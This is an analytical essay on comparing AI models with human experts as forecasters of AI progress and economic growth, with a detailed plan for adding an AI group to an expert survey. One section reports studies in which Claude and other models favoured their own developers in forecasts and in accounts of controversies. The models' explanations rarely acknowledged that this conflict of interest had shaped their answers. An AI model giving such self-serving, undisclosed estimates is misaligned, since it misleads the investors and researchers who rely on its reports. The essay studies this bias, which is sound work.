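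A model can therefore overestimate what it can do today and still expect the field to advance too slowly. In a survey about economic growth, the two errors could cancel out. A model might give rapid progress too low a probability but exaggerate how much such progress would add to growth. Its overall growth forecast could then look sensible, and only its separate answers about each scenario would reveal the errors.

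### The developer's commercial stake

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favor the companies that made them. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. The researchers changed only the company's name. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

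The company's name could legitimately affect the answer to this question if the model interpreted it as being about that company's prospects. A second test makes this explanation less plausible. The user shows the model a tweet by the AI critic Gary Marcus arguing that language models won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can. The user then asks for the chance that any company will reach AGI with language models. The researchers added a different company's name to the end of the tweet each time. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the name was Anthropic.

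Readers often could not detect the bias from the models' explanations. In the bubble test, explanations from Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. In the AGI test, most didn't mention the conflict at all. Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank companies because they developed most of the tests on Claude models, which makes those models look worse. They also describe many of the biases as small.

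A model can favor its maker in one kind of answer and not in another. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested how models discuss controversies involving AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI presented their own makers' controversies more favorably than other models did, but the paper found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. OpenAI's models were biased on this test but not in Betley and colleagues' forecasts.

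The survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues covers the whole economy, so a preference for one AI company should have little effect on the answers. A bias in favor of AI in general would matter more, and changing the company's name can't reveal it, since the bias would be the same for every name. Adding models from more companies might not remove it, because all AI developers benefit if investors expect rapid progress. Researchers can detect it only by comparing forecasts with outcomes. The tests of dates suggest that, so far, any such bias has been too weak to make models' forecasts of advances too early.

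### Forecasts that influence what they predict

A forecast about AI policy might help to make itself come true by changing what people fund. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's forecast was 1% and Preseen's was 2.2%. The blogger, who belongs to a movement that is putting money and effort into such a treaty, had "an 'uh oh' moment" at the numbers but did not give up. If the movement's donors had believed the forecasts and withdrawn their money, the treaty would have become less likely.

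When a forecast affects the outcome, a question can have more than one correct forecast. Suppose a treaty has a 2% chance with funding and a 0.5% chance without it, and donors give money only if the forecast is at least 1%. A published forecast of 2% would be correct because donors would keep giving, and a forecast of 0.5% would also be correct because they would stop. A good record of accuracy wouldn't help a forecaster decide which one to publish.

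A published warning can make the event it predicts less likely. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident is 30%, but publishing that forecast would prompt precautions that reduce the chance to 10%. A forecaster who published 10% instead would also be wrong, because nobody would take precautions and the chance would stay at 30%.

No study appears to have measured whether AI forecasts change outcomes in this way. A single survey is unlikely to affect economic growth in 2050. The risk is larger when a popular model repeats a forecast to many investors and officials, because they would all act on the same number.

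### An early attempt: *AI Predicts AGI*

In December 2024, Davide, Torre and colleagues published *AI Predicts AGI*, which gives 16 models' probabilities that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. The probabilities ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of 12.5%. The team noted that the median was close to the 10% chance by 2027 in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, and took this as a sign that language models are useful for complex, speculative forecasts.

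The prompt had a large influence on the answers. It set three demanding conditions for AGI:

- An AI system wins a journalism prize under a human pen name.
- An AI system discovers an unexpected cancer treatment while working with researchers who don't know it is an AI.
- An AI system runs a multinational company for a year and makes record profits.

The prompt also gave the models a starting probability of 1%, and most of their responses described updating from it. Going from 1% to 12.5% multiplies the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), by about 14. Had the prompt started at 5%, multiplying the odds by the same amount would have led to about 43%. The choice of starting point may therefore have affected the median as much as any information the models had about AI.

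The comparison with the survey has problems too. The models had three more years for AGI to arrive, and people who give 10% by 2027 would presumably give more by 2030. The survey also asked when such AI would be feasible if science continued without disruption, which is a different question from whether three specific events would happen. Davide and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in wording rule out a strict comparison. (The paper is also inconsistent about which model was the most optimistic. Its abstract attributes the 47.6% to GPT-4o, while its detailed results attribute it to pplx-70b-online and give 45% for GPT-4o.)

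Even close agreement on identical questions would have shown only that the models could produce numbers similar to the researchers'. The models might have reached those numbers by reasoning, or taken them from the survey or other forecasts. Several cited existing predictions, such as Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 for AGI. Agreement also wouldn't show that the models' forecasts were accurate, because nobody has been able to score the survey's own forecasts.

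As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the test with newer models. The AGI question in *Value Leakage* comes closest, but it was designed to measure bias. People's AGI forecasts also depend heavily on the definition. In the April–May 2026 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. The panel's definition required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

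### The record of human forecasts

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's contest on long-term risks, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* lists MATH, MMLU and QuALITY as benchmarks on which both groups underestimated progress. But both groups overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they weren't simply skeptical of new technology.

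The same pattern appears in more recent forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The gap is less dramatic than it sounds because the score is based on only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three, according to a comment on the institute's post.

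In the April–May 2026 round, the panel forecast the longest task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, an organization that tests AI models, tracks this for software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best result rose from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.1 hours before it closed, almost as high as the experts' median forecast for December.

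In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months usually took between six and 18 months. The table combines his figures with the panel's.

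| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems | Experts: 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, all for the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
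| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd focuses on questions he had forecast himself, so his sample is not random. Most forecasters expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

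The experts' lead over superforecasters may not last. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society about twice as much as experts had.

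### The 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one. According to Astral Codex Ten, "top human and AI superforecasters" in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. The blog doesn't name these forecasters or give the wording of their question, so the forecast can't be used to judge any particular AI system or AI models as a group.

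AI produced computer-checked proofs for two of the problems before the end of the year. On September 8, OpenAI published the work of 10,000 AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accuse the company of racing to publish before them after learning of their work. In November, Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, on the blog thezvi, says that the communities around Lean, a proof-checking program, have verified the proof. It also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

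Several forecasts with known authors were also too slow:

- In December 2024, the median of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054, according to Todd.
- Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027.
- The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a median chance of about 20% by 2030, among both experts and superforecasters.
- Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI system working independently would solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median of its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

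These questions are about different events, and how they resolve could depend on the details. The panel counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute did, and the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only a 2% chance by 2027 because of this rule. He will probably score very well on that forecast, even though AI produced proofs for two of the problems in 2026.

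The same ambiguity affects the 5% forecast. Its squared error is 0.95² ≈ 0.90 if the question was whether AI would find a solution in 2026, but will be 0.05² = 0.0025 if the question required the Clay Institute's acceptance. The institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive the prize, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes' *Who Will Get the Prize for Solving the Riemann Hypothesis, the Mathematician or the AI?*, citing the BBC. The institute's president said that the rules date from before the era of AI. Astral Codex Ten treats the forecast as a clear miss, which is right only if the question was about finding a solution.

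### One large miss or a faulty method

Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations for why forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Some experts see no problem with the forecasters' method. Progress in AI tends to raise results on many tests at once, so a single surprise can make dozens of forecasts wrong in the same direction. On this view, forecasters made one large mistake about the years from 2022 to 2026 and may well do better in future. Others think the method fails for AI. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in the past, then adjust it slightly. In AI, this may work worse than reasoning from a big idea, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it.

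The number of independent mistakes is certainly much smaller than the number of wrong forecasts. The forecasts were made on three separate occasions, in 2022, late 2025 and spring 2026, and people could take new information into account each time. If forecasters were as likely to be too fast as too slow on each occasion, the probability of being too slow all three times would still be 1/8, which is far too high to rule out bad luck.

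The size and timing of the errors are more troubling. The spring 2026 panelists could have known how earlier forecasts had turned out, yet the record nearly reached their forecasts for December before the survey closed. If the problem had been a single past surprise, people who had seen it should have been able to correct for it.

Mayland's reasoning about the Millennium Prize problems shows how a base rate can mislead. He estimated that the seven problems had been around for an average of about 100 years, and mathematicians had solved one, which is one solution in about 700 problem-years. With six problems left, that rate implies a chance of 6/700 ≈ 0.9% a year that anyone solves one, with or without AI. Compared with this, even a 5% forecast looks bold. But the rate comes from a century of work by human mathematicians, so it is weak evidence about what thousands of AI agents working at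 once could do.

Mayland also used other evidence. He gave a 40% chance by 2030, about twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the seven problems. Later reports suggested that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI published a proof for that problem only slightly later than Hassabis had suggested DeepMind might. Mathematicians had also been changing their minds about the problem. One told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody had believed the equations could break down in the way the solution shows, but results on related equations had gradually made it seem possible. A forecaster who knew this had better evidence than the average age of the seven problems.

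Past data on AI's own progress would have been more useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into one scale of AI capability. It found that extending the trend from September 2024 would have underestimated later progress only slightly. The models that later set new records were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step, so the trend remained fairly accurate despite a real change in technique.

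Forecasts also depend on how the forecaster extends a trend. Todd admits he underestimated how small early progress on a test can look. Going from 2% to 4% is a doubling, just like going from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, three years later it will be 10% if it keeps gaining two points a year, or 32% if it keeps doubling. Todd also kept his forecasts about halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but progress continued on the faster one.

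Forecasters of AI capability did badly when they counted how rarely something had happened before, or expected progress to slow down. They would have done better to extend the recent trend. These results do not show that base rates fail for AI in general. The trend may also slow, and forecasters who extend it will then be too optimistic. The finding may not apply to the economy, where those who expected little change have been right so far, so a study of economic growth should not raise all its forecasts just because people underestimated AI's performance on tests.

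AI models might share the human error, since they learned from human forecasts and some of their prompts tell them to favor the status quo. But there is little published evidence on this beyond the date predictions in Wu and colleagues' test and the 5% forecast, whose authors are unknown.

### Telling a model to assume fast progress

A simple remedy would be to tell an AI forecaster to adopt the views of people who expect very rapid AI progress, of the kind *AI 2027* predicts. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that this prompt makes the forecaster give higher estimates on all AI-related questions without really working out the implications. They gave no figures, so it is unclear how strong the effect is or which models it applies to.

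In its simplest form, this would mean multiplying the odds of every event by the same number. If the number is 3, a 10% forecast becomes 25% and a 50% forecast becomes 75%. Someone who had thought through the consequences would change some forecasts a lot and others hardly at all, and would lower some. Rapid progress should make it more likely that AI companies earn huge revenues, but less likely that they still hire many junior programmers. It could make a treaty to slow down AI more likely if governments become alarmed, or less likely if they are racing each other.

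The wording of the prompt may be part of the cause. It asks the model to answer as someone with certain opinions would, which is a kind of persona, and in other studies personas have changed models' numbers without making them more accurate. A model has probably read many statements by people with those opinions about when powerful AI will arrive, and far fewer about how it would affect hiring or a particular treaty. The easiest way to imitate them is to raise every number. This would loosely follow the instruction, but a researcher would learn nothing from it about the consequences of rapid progress.

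Researchers could instead describe a world in which AI has progressed rapidly and ask models what would follow, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues did with people. Models would then make a conditional forecast rather than adopt a persona, but they have also done poorly at conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten also raises the concern that whatever makes AI forecasters underestimate the speed of AI progress might distort their reasoning about a world with very capable AI.

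The median economist in the survey expected rapid AI progress to raise growth around 2050 but lower labor force participation, which offers a way to check models' forecasts. A model that merely raises its estimates would give higher figures for both. If a model instead predicts higher growth and lower participation, it might have reasoned about the economy, or it might have learned from its training data that people expect AI to replace workers. Its written reasons would help show which, especially if they explain who stops working and why the economy still grows.

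## How to design a study with an AI group

Suppose a research team repeats the survey by Karger and colleagues with economists, AI experts and superforecasters, and adds AI models as a fourth group. Every respondent, human or AI, forecasts GDP growth and labor force participation for 2030 and 2050, first without assuming a scenario and then under each of the three AI scenarios. That makes 16 forecasts per respondent (2 outcomes × 2 years × 4 conditions), plus a probability for each scenario.

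### Choosing the aim

An AI group can serve as a contestant, a reasoning style or a simulation of people, and each role needs a different design.

| Aim | AI respondents | What they may read | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The strongest systems available | Everything, including human forecasts | Error once the outcome is known |
| Reasoning style | Several models with a neutral prompt | What the human panel could read | Differences from the human groups that survive rewording |
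| Simulation | Models with the profile of a real respondent | That person's earlier answers | Match with that person's new answers |

One set of AI answers can't serve all three aims of accuracy, reasoning style and simulation. A system that reads the economists' forecasts may become more accurate, but its agreement with them is then uninformative. For this survey, reasoning style is the sensible main aim because the team can report on it as soon as the survey closes. To measure accuracy, the team needs a separate set of short-run questions. Simulation adds little when real economists are taking part.

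### Four conditions

The team should run the AI group in four conditions:

- **Model alone.** The model receives the questions, definitions and historical data that the people receive, and nothing else.
- **Model with search.** The same model can also search the web.
- **Forecasting system.** A specialised program, like the one that Alur and colleagues built, answers the questions.
- **Model with human reasons.** The model with search also reads the human panel's written reasons, with the figures removed.

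Comparing the first two conditions shows how much current information matters. It matters a lot on short-run questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a live test in which removing search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times as high. No news article contains the growth rate for 2050, so a large difference between the two conditions on that question would be suspicious. The team should check which page caused it, since that page may contain somebody else's forecast.

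A forecasting system differs from a model with search in its underlying model, its search tool and its method of combining answers. If their forecasts differ, the team can't tell which of these is the cause. The team could rule out the underlying model by asking the developer to use one of the models from the other conditions.

The team should run the first three conditions before anyone sees the human results, and the fourth after the survey closes. It could also do the reverse and show half the superforecasters the models' reasons after they have submitted their own forecasts. If only the models shift their forecasts toward the other group's, an average of the two groups would count the human arguments twice.

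### Baselines

A forecast of 2.5% growth means little unless readers can compare it with forecasts that are already freely available. Karger and colleagues compared their economists' forecasts with nine outside forecasts for 2025–2029. Eight ranged from 1.9% to 2.1%, and the White House budget office forecast 2.8%. For 2045–2049 they had only two outside forecasts, of 1.3% and 1.6%. Some of these figures are for potential GDP, which is what the economy could sustainably produce, so the study team must note which quantity each figure measures.

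The Congressional Budget Office projects labor force participation of 62.1% around 2050, nearly four points above the economists' median forecast of 58.3%. A model that answers 62% may simply have repeated the official projection.

The result of a trend extrapolation depends on its starting date. The participation rate was 63.3% in February 2020, 62.6% in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Extending the decline since February 2020 in a straight line gives about 57% at the start of 2050, while extending the decline since January 2025 gives about 49%. The team therefore has to fix the starting date in advance. Otherwise it could choose the baseline that makes its favorite group look good.

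Official projections don't give separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress, so a useful baseline for the conditional questions is to predict that the scenario makes no difference. This baseline can be hard to beat. All eleven models did worse than it in the main test of effect sizes in Freeciv.

### Models, runs and dates

Five models from five developers would be a reasonable start, since models from one company tend to make the same mistakes. The team asks each model every question in three wordings, including the exact one the human forecasters see, and runs each wording 20 times. With 17 questions, that is 5 × 3 × 20 × 17 = 5,100 answers per condition. If repeated answers about growth have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of 0.5 / √20 ≈ 0.11 percentage points.

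An AI group would cost much less than a group of human experts. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the 15 best entrants in Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 per question, usually on many calls to a model. Even if each answer cost that much, 5,100 answers would come to about $7,100. Karger and colleagues paid their experts $100 an hour, so 121 experts working the average of eight hours would cost about $97,000.

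Their survey stayed open for four and a half months, long enough for the economic news to change. The team could run the models every two weeks and compare each person's forecasts with those from the nearest run, to avoid the mismatched dates of the Bright Line Watch survey. If a developer releases a better model while the survey is open, the team should add it as a new respondent and keep the old one.

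The team should save every prompt, setting, raw answer and retrieved page, along with the exact model version. At least one model should have downloadable weights, the files that make up the model. Companies withdraw old models, but a team that has stored the weights can still run that model in 2030.

Finally, the team should register its plan publicly before collecting any answers. Comparing each of five models with each of three human groups on 16 forecasts takes 240 comparisons, and about 12 of them would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. The plan should name one main comparison, such as the AI group's median forecast for growth in 2050 under rapid progress against the economists' median. It should also set rules for handling refusals, contradictory answers and suspected contamination, with the same rules on contradictions for people and models.

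### Comparing one with one and several with several

A reader objected to the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of a single model with the median of a crowd. The reader thought it would be fairer to compare one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters. The choice of comparison can reverse which group appears more accurate.

Suppose a typical economist's growth forecast misses by 1 percentage point and a typical model's by 0.8. The economists' errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.7. Using the earlier formula for the variance of an average, and assuming that neither group has a shared bias, the typical errors are:

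| Comparison | Economists | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One economist, one model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Average of five economists, average of five models | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Average of 69 economists, one model | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The typical model is more accurate than the typical economist, but the combined forecast of five economists is slightly more accurate than that of five models because the economists' errors cancel out more. Both results would be worth publishing, and a headline that gave only one would mislead.

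The team must first take the median of each model's 60 answers to a question, so that each model counts once. To compare individuals, the team scores each economist separately and averages the scores, then does the same for the models. To compare groups of five, it draws five economists at random, takes their median forecast, and repeats this a thousand times.

It isn't always obvious what counts as one AI forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that Cassi AI's entry on ForecastBench combines forecasts from several models, and that another model analyzes their reasoning before the final forecast. This is more like a committee than an individual, so the reader's objection applies mainly to models used on their own. It would be fairer to compare such a system with a team of people who can talk to one another, which is how Good Judgment says superforecasters normally work. Good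 Judgment would like an ongoing contest in which people and models update their forecasts in public, on topics nominated by decision-makers. A single survey could at least put half its superforecasters into teams.

Comparing the best economist with the best model favors the economist, because a group of 69 people has more chances to produce a lucky top score than a group of five models. To avoid this, the team can pick the best of each group on half the questions and compare them on the other half.

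The same care applies to differences between forecasts that nobody can score yet. A model that forecasts 8% growth in 2050 under rapid progress would not stand out among the AI experts. Their median is 5.3%, but the middle half of their forecasts ranges from 3.1% to 10%.

### Comparing the written reasons

To find out whether models reason differently, the team needs coders to mark which considerations each explanation contains without knowing who wrote it. The team removes names, formatting and phrases such as "as an AI model", then gives the coders all the explanations in random order. Coders should also guess whether each author was a person or a model. If half the explanations come from models and the coders guess right 90% of the time, the blinding has failed, and the coders' expectations about AI may have influenced the coding.

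Rewriting all the explanations in one style would better hide who wrote them. But a model would probably have to do the rewriting, and it might drop an unusual argument or replace it with a familiar one. A safer approach is to code a sample in both its original and rewritten forms and see whether the results change.

The team should draw the list of considerations from both the human and the model explanations. If it uses only the human ones, any new argument that only the models make will end up under "other". If language models do some of the coding, as they did for Karger and colleagues, no model should code its own explanations, and two people should check a sample.

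Simple agreement between coders can mislead when a consideration is rare. Suppose two coders each mark an investment bubble in 10% of explanations and agree 90% of the time. Coders who marked 10% at random would agree 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of the time. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

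That is well below the 1 of perfect agreement, so the team should tighten its definition of a bubble before comparing groups.

Longer explanations mention more things, so the team could ask everyone for the three considerations that affected their forecast most, in at most 200 words. Karger and colleagues also gave people a reason to be thoughtful by promising ten $500 prizes for the best expert explanations. Models should at least receive the same instruction about what makes an explanation good.

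### How many questions an accuracy claim needs

A test of accuracy begins with the difference between two forecasters' squared errors on each question. If a model gives 80% to an event, an economist gives 70% and the event happens, the difference is 0.2² − 0.3² = −0.05, in the model's favor. Let δ be the average difference the team wants to detect and σ the standard deviation of the differences. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning that the test finds a real gap of that size four times out of five, the number of questions is:

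*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

With σ = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, this gives (2.8 × 10)² = 784, or about 780 questions. Detecting a gap half as large would require four times as many questions.

| Average Brier difference to detect | Independent questions needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.005 | about 3,140 |
| 0.01 | about 780 |
| 0.017 | about 270 |
| 0.05 | about 30 |

The third row shows how far superforecasters led the best models in an earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The two sides answered different questions, so the institute could not calculate the difference between them on each question. Giving everyone the same questions removes much of the luck that affects both sides and is one of the easiest improvements to make.

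*AI forecasting in 2026* describes a live test of Alur and colleagues' system on 64 markets, which the team considered too few to distinguish the system's performance from the market's. With σ = 0.10, a test with 64 questions would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.035 or larger.

Showing parity takes slightly more questions. If two forecasters are equally accurate, a study needs about 860 questions, under the same assumptions, to show with 80% power that they are within 0.01 of each other.

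All these figures assume independent questions. If the team asks ten questions about each event and the differences within each set have a correlation of 0.3, it needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many questions, or about 2,900. Questions about growth, wages and employment in the same year are likely to be correlated.

The survey produces at most four outcomes, for growth and participation in each of two years. That is too few to support any claim about a small difference in accuracy, so the team would need a separate, larger test. Alur and colleagues assembled 1,610 questions from a prediction market, which shows that large sets are feasible. The main limit is the number of human answers. If each of 121 experts answered 20 of 784 questions, each question would receive about three human answers, which is enough to compare typical individuals but not large panels.

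### Linking 2050 to questions that resolve sooner

The team can also ask about indicators that will be known within a few years and should help predict outcomes in 2050. An indicator is useful only if its result would change the long-run forecast, so respondents should say in advance how much different results would change theirs.

Suppose an economist gives a 20% chance that growth around 2050 will exceed 4%. She also gives a 20% chance that productivity will grow by more than 2% in 2028. If it does, she would raise her long-run forecast to 40%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15%. These answers are consistent, since 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%. A second indicator that would move her forecast only to 22% or 19.5% isn't worth asking about.

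The best indicators are those the groups disagree on. If the AI group gives a 60% chance of fast productivity growth in 2028 and the economists give 20%, the outcome will match one group's forecast better than the other's. Other candidates are labor force participation among young people, business investment in AI and the share of firms using it.

This method scores forecasts of the indicator but doesn't test whether the indicator predicts outcomes in 2050. The AI group might be right about productivity in 2028 but wrong that the improvement will last. The indicators may also fail to show which group is more accurate, as happened with the near-term questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

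Direct evidence takes decades to collect. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, draws on research that began in 1988 and expanded in 1997, which they analyzed in 2022–2023. A study of AI forecasters could take as long, which is another reason to store at least one of the models.

### Asking respondents to predict other groups' answers

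The team can also ask each group to predict the other groups' median forecasts, then score those predictions against the actual medians as soon as the survey closes. If economists accurately predict the AI experts' growth forecast but still disagree with it, they probably know the experts' view and reject it, whereas if they get it badly wrong, they may not have heard the arguments.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) used a related method for its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, which led to a dispute over what the answers meant. Respondents forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported the average expert's answer of 23% for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

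*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of panelists will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean they have a 55% chance of winning.

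One of the survey's researchers, writing in a personal capacity, defended settling the question by the panel's later judgment, arguing that this lets researchers reward good predictions even when the scenarios are too complex for a simple factual test. The researcher also cited earlier work on scoring forecasts against other people's judgments. By early December the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

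The critic was right about the reporting, because a predicted share equals a probability only in special cases. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of panelists to choose it if it happens and 10% to choose it otherwise. The average share she expects is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%, close to her 20%. But her median expectation is 10%, because she thinks rapid progress is unlikely. If she expected the panelists to be unanimous and correct, her average would be 20% and her median would be 0%. The question didn't specify whether respondents should give the average or the median.

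The argument for incentives still holds, so the team should ask two separate questions: "What is the probability that rapid progress will be the best match?" and "What share of the panel will choose it?" Karger and colleagues avoided part of the problem by asking for the probability of each scenario, but they too let a panel of experts decide which scenario is the best match. Their figures are therefore probabilities that the panel will choose each scenario, which could differ from respondents' own judgments if respondents expect the panel to be wrong.

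Another criticism in the post was that even the slow scenario assumes considerable progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. Someone who expects AI to stagnate still has to choose it, and its label may persuade others that this much progress is the minimum. The researcher replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. A new survey could add a scenario with almost no progress and show it to a random half of the respondents, both people and models. Comparing the two halves would show how much the scenarios offered affect each group's answers.

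Predicting other people's answers doesn't test knowledge about the economy. If the team pays for accurate predictions of this kind, respondents also have a reason to move toward the consensus they expect and leave out what only they know. If models haven't seen the results, their success would mainly show that they simulate people well. The team should keep these predictions separate from each group's own forecasts.

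### The Atlantic Council's chatbot exercise

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank on international affairs, has already put the questions from an expert survey to AI chatbots. For *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), it surveyed 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners from 72 countries about the next ten years, between November 14 and December 5, 2025. Of those surveyed, 58% expected artificial general intelligence by 2036, and more than 40% expected another world war.

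The Atlantic Council's technology experts then gave chatbots questions from the survey. The council's written account refers readers to three short videos for the results and includes edited comments from the experts. It omits the chatbots' names and versions, the prompts, the dates, the number of runs and the answers, so nobody could use it to repeat the exercise or tell whether the chatbots had access to the human results.

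The comments are opinions about AI forecasting, not findings. Tess deBlanc-Knowles would not trust current systems to forecast global affairs reliably, because human decisions drive so many events. In her example, a model could identify the likely contenders for a football championship but not foresee an injury to a star player. Human forecasters can't foresee the injury either, so the example doesn't show that people would do better. Trey Herr objects that predicting the future is a big, unbounded question for a language model. Most of the survey's questions were much narrower, and AI systems have since come close to the best human forecasters on narrow short-run questions.

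Even with a complete record, the question would have needed a different format. The 58% is the share of respondents who expect artificial general intelligence, not the probability they assign to it. If people say yes whenever they think an event is more likely than not, their average probability could be anywhere from about 29% to 79%. At the low end, 58% of respondents are barely over 50% and the rest are at zero. At the high end, 58% are certain and the rest are just under 50%. A chatbot that answered "58%" would therefore not necessarily agree with the panel, and a "yes" would count as only one respondent's answer.

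The council could fix this with little extra work in its next survey by asking people and models for probabilities, in the same words and during the same three weeks. It could also use the existing questions to test simulation by having models predict what share of experts will say yes. Because the survey is annual, an obvious baseline is to repeat the previous year's result.

| Share of respondents who expected | Previous survey | Late 2025 |
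| --- | --- | --- |
| China to try to take Taiwan by force | 65% | 70% |
| The war in Ukraine to become a frozen conflict | 43% | 52% |
| No use of nuclear weapons | 52% | 78% |
| Europe to achieve strategic autonomy | 48% | 57% |
| AI to have a positive effect on global affairs | 58% | 56% |

On these five questions, repeating the old figures would have produced an average error of 10 points, mostly because of the large change on nuclear weapons. If a chatbot had done clearly better across the whole survey before the council published the results, it would have shown some ability to predict how expert opinion was changing. This comparison doesn't test whether the experts were right, and most of their forecasts won't resolve until 2036.
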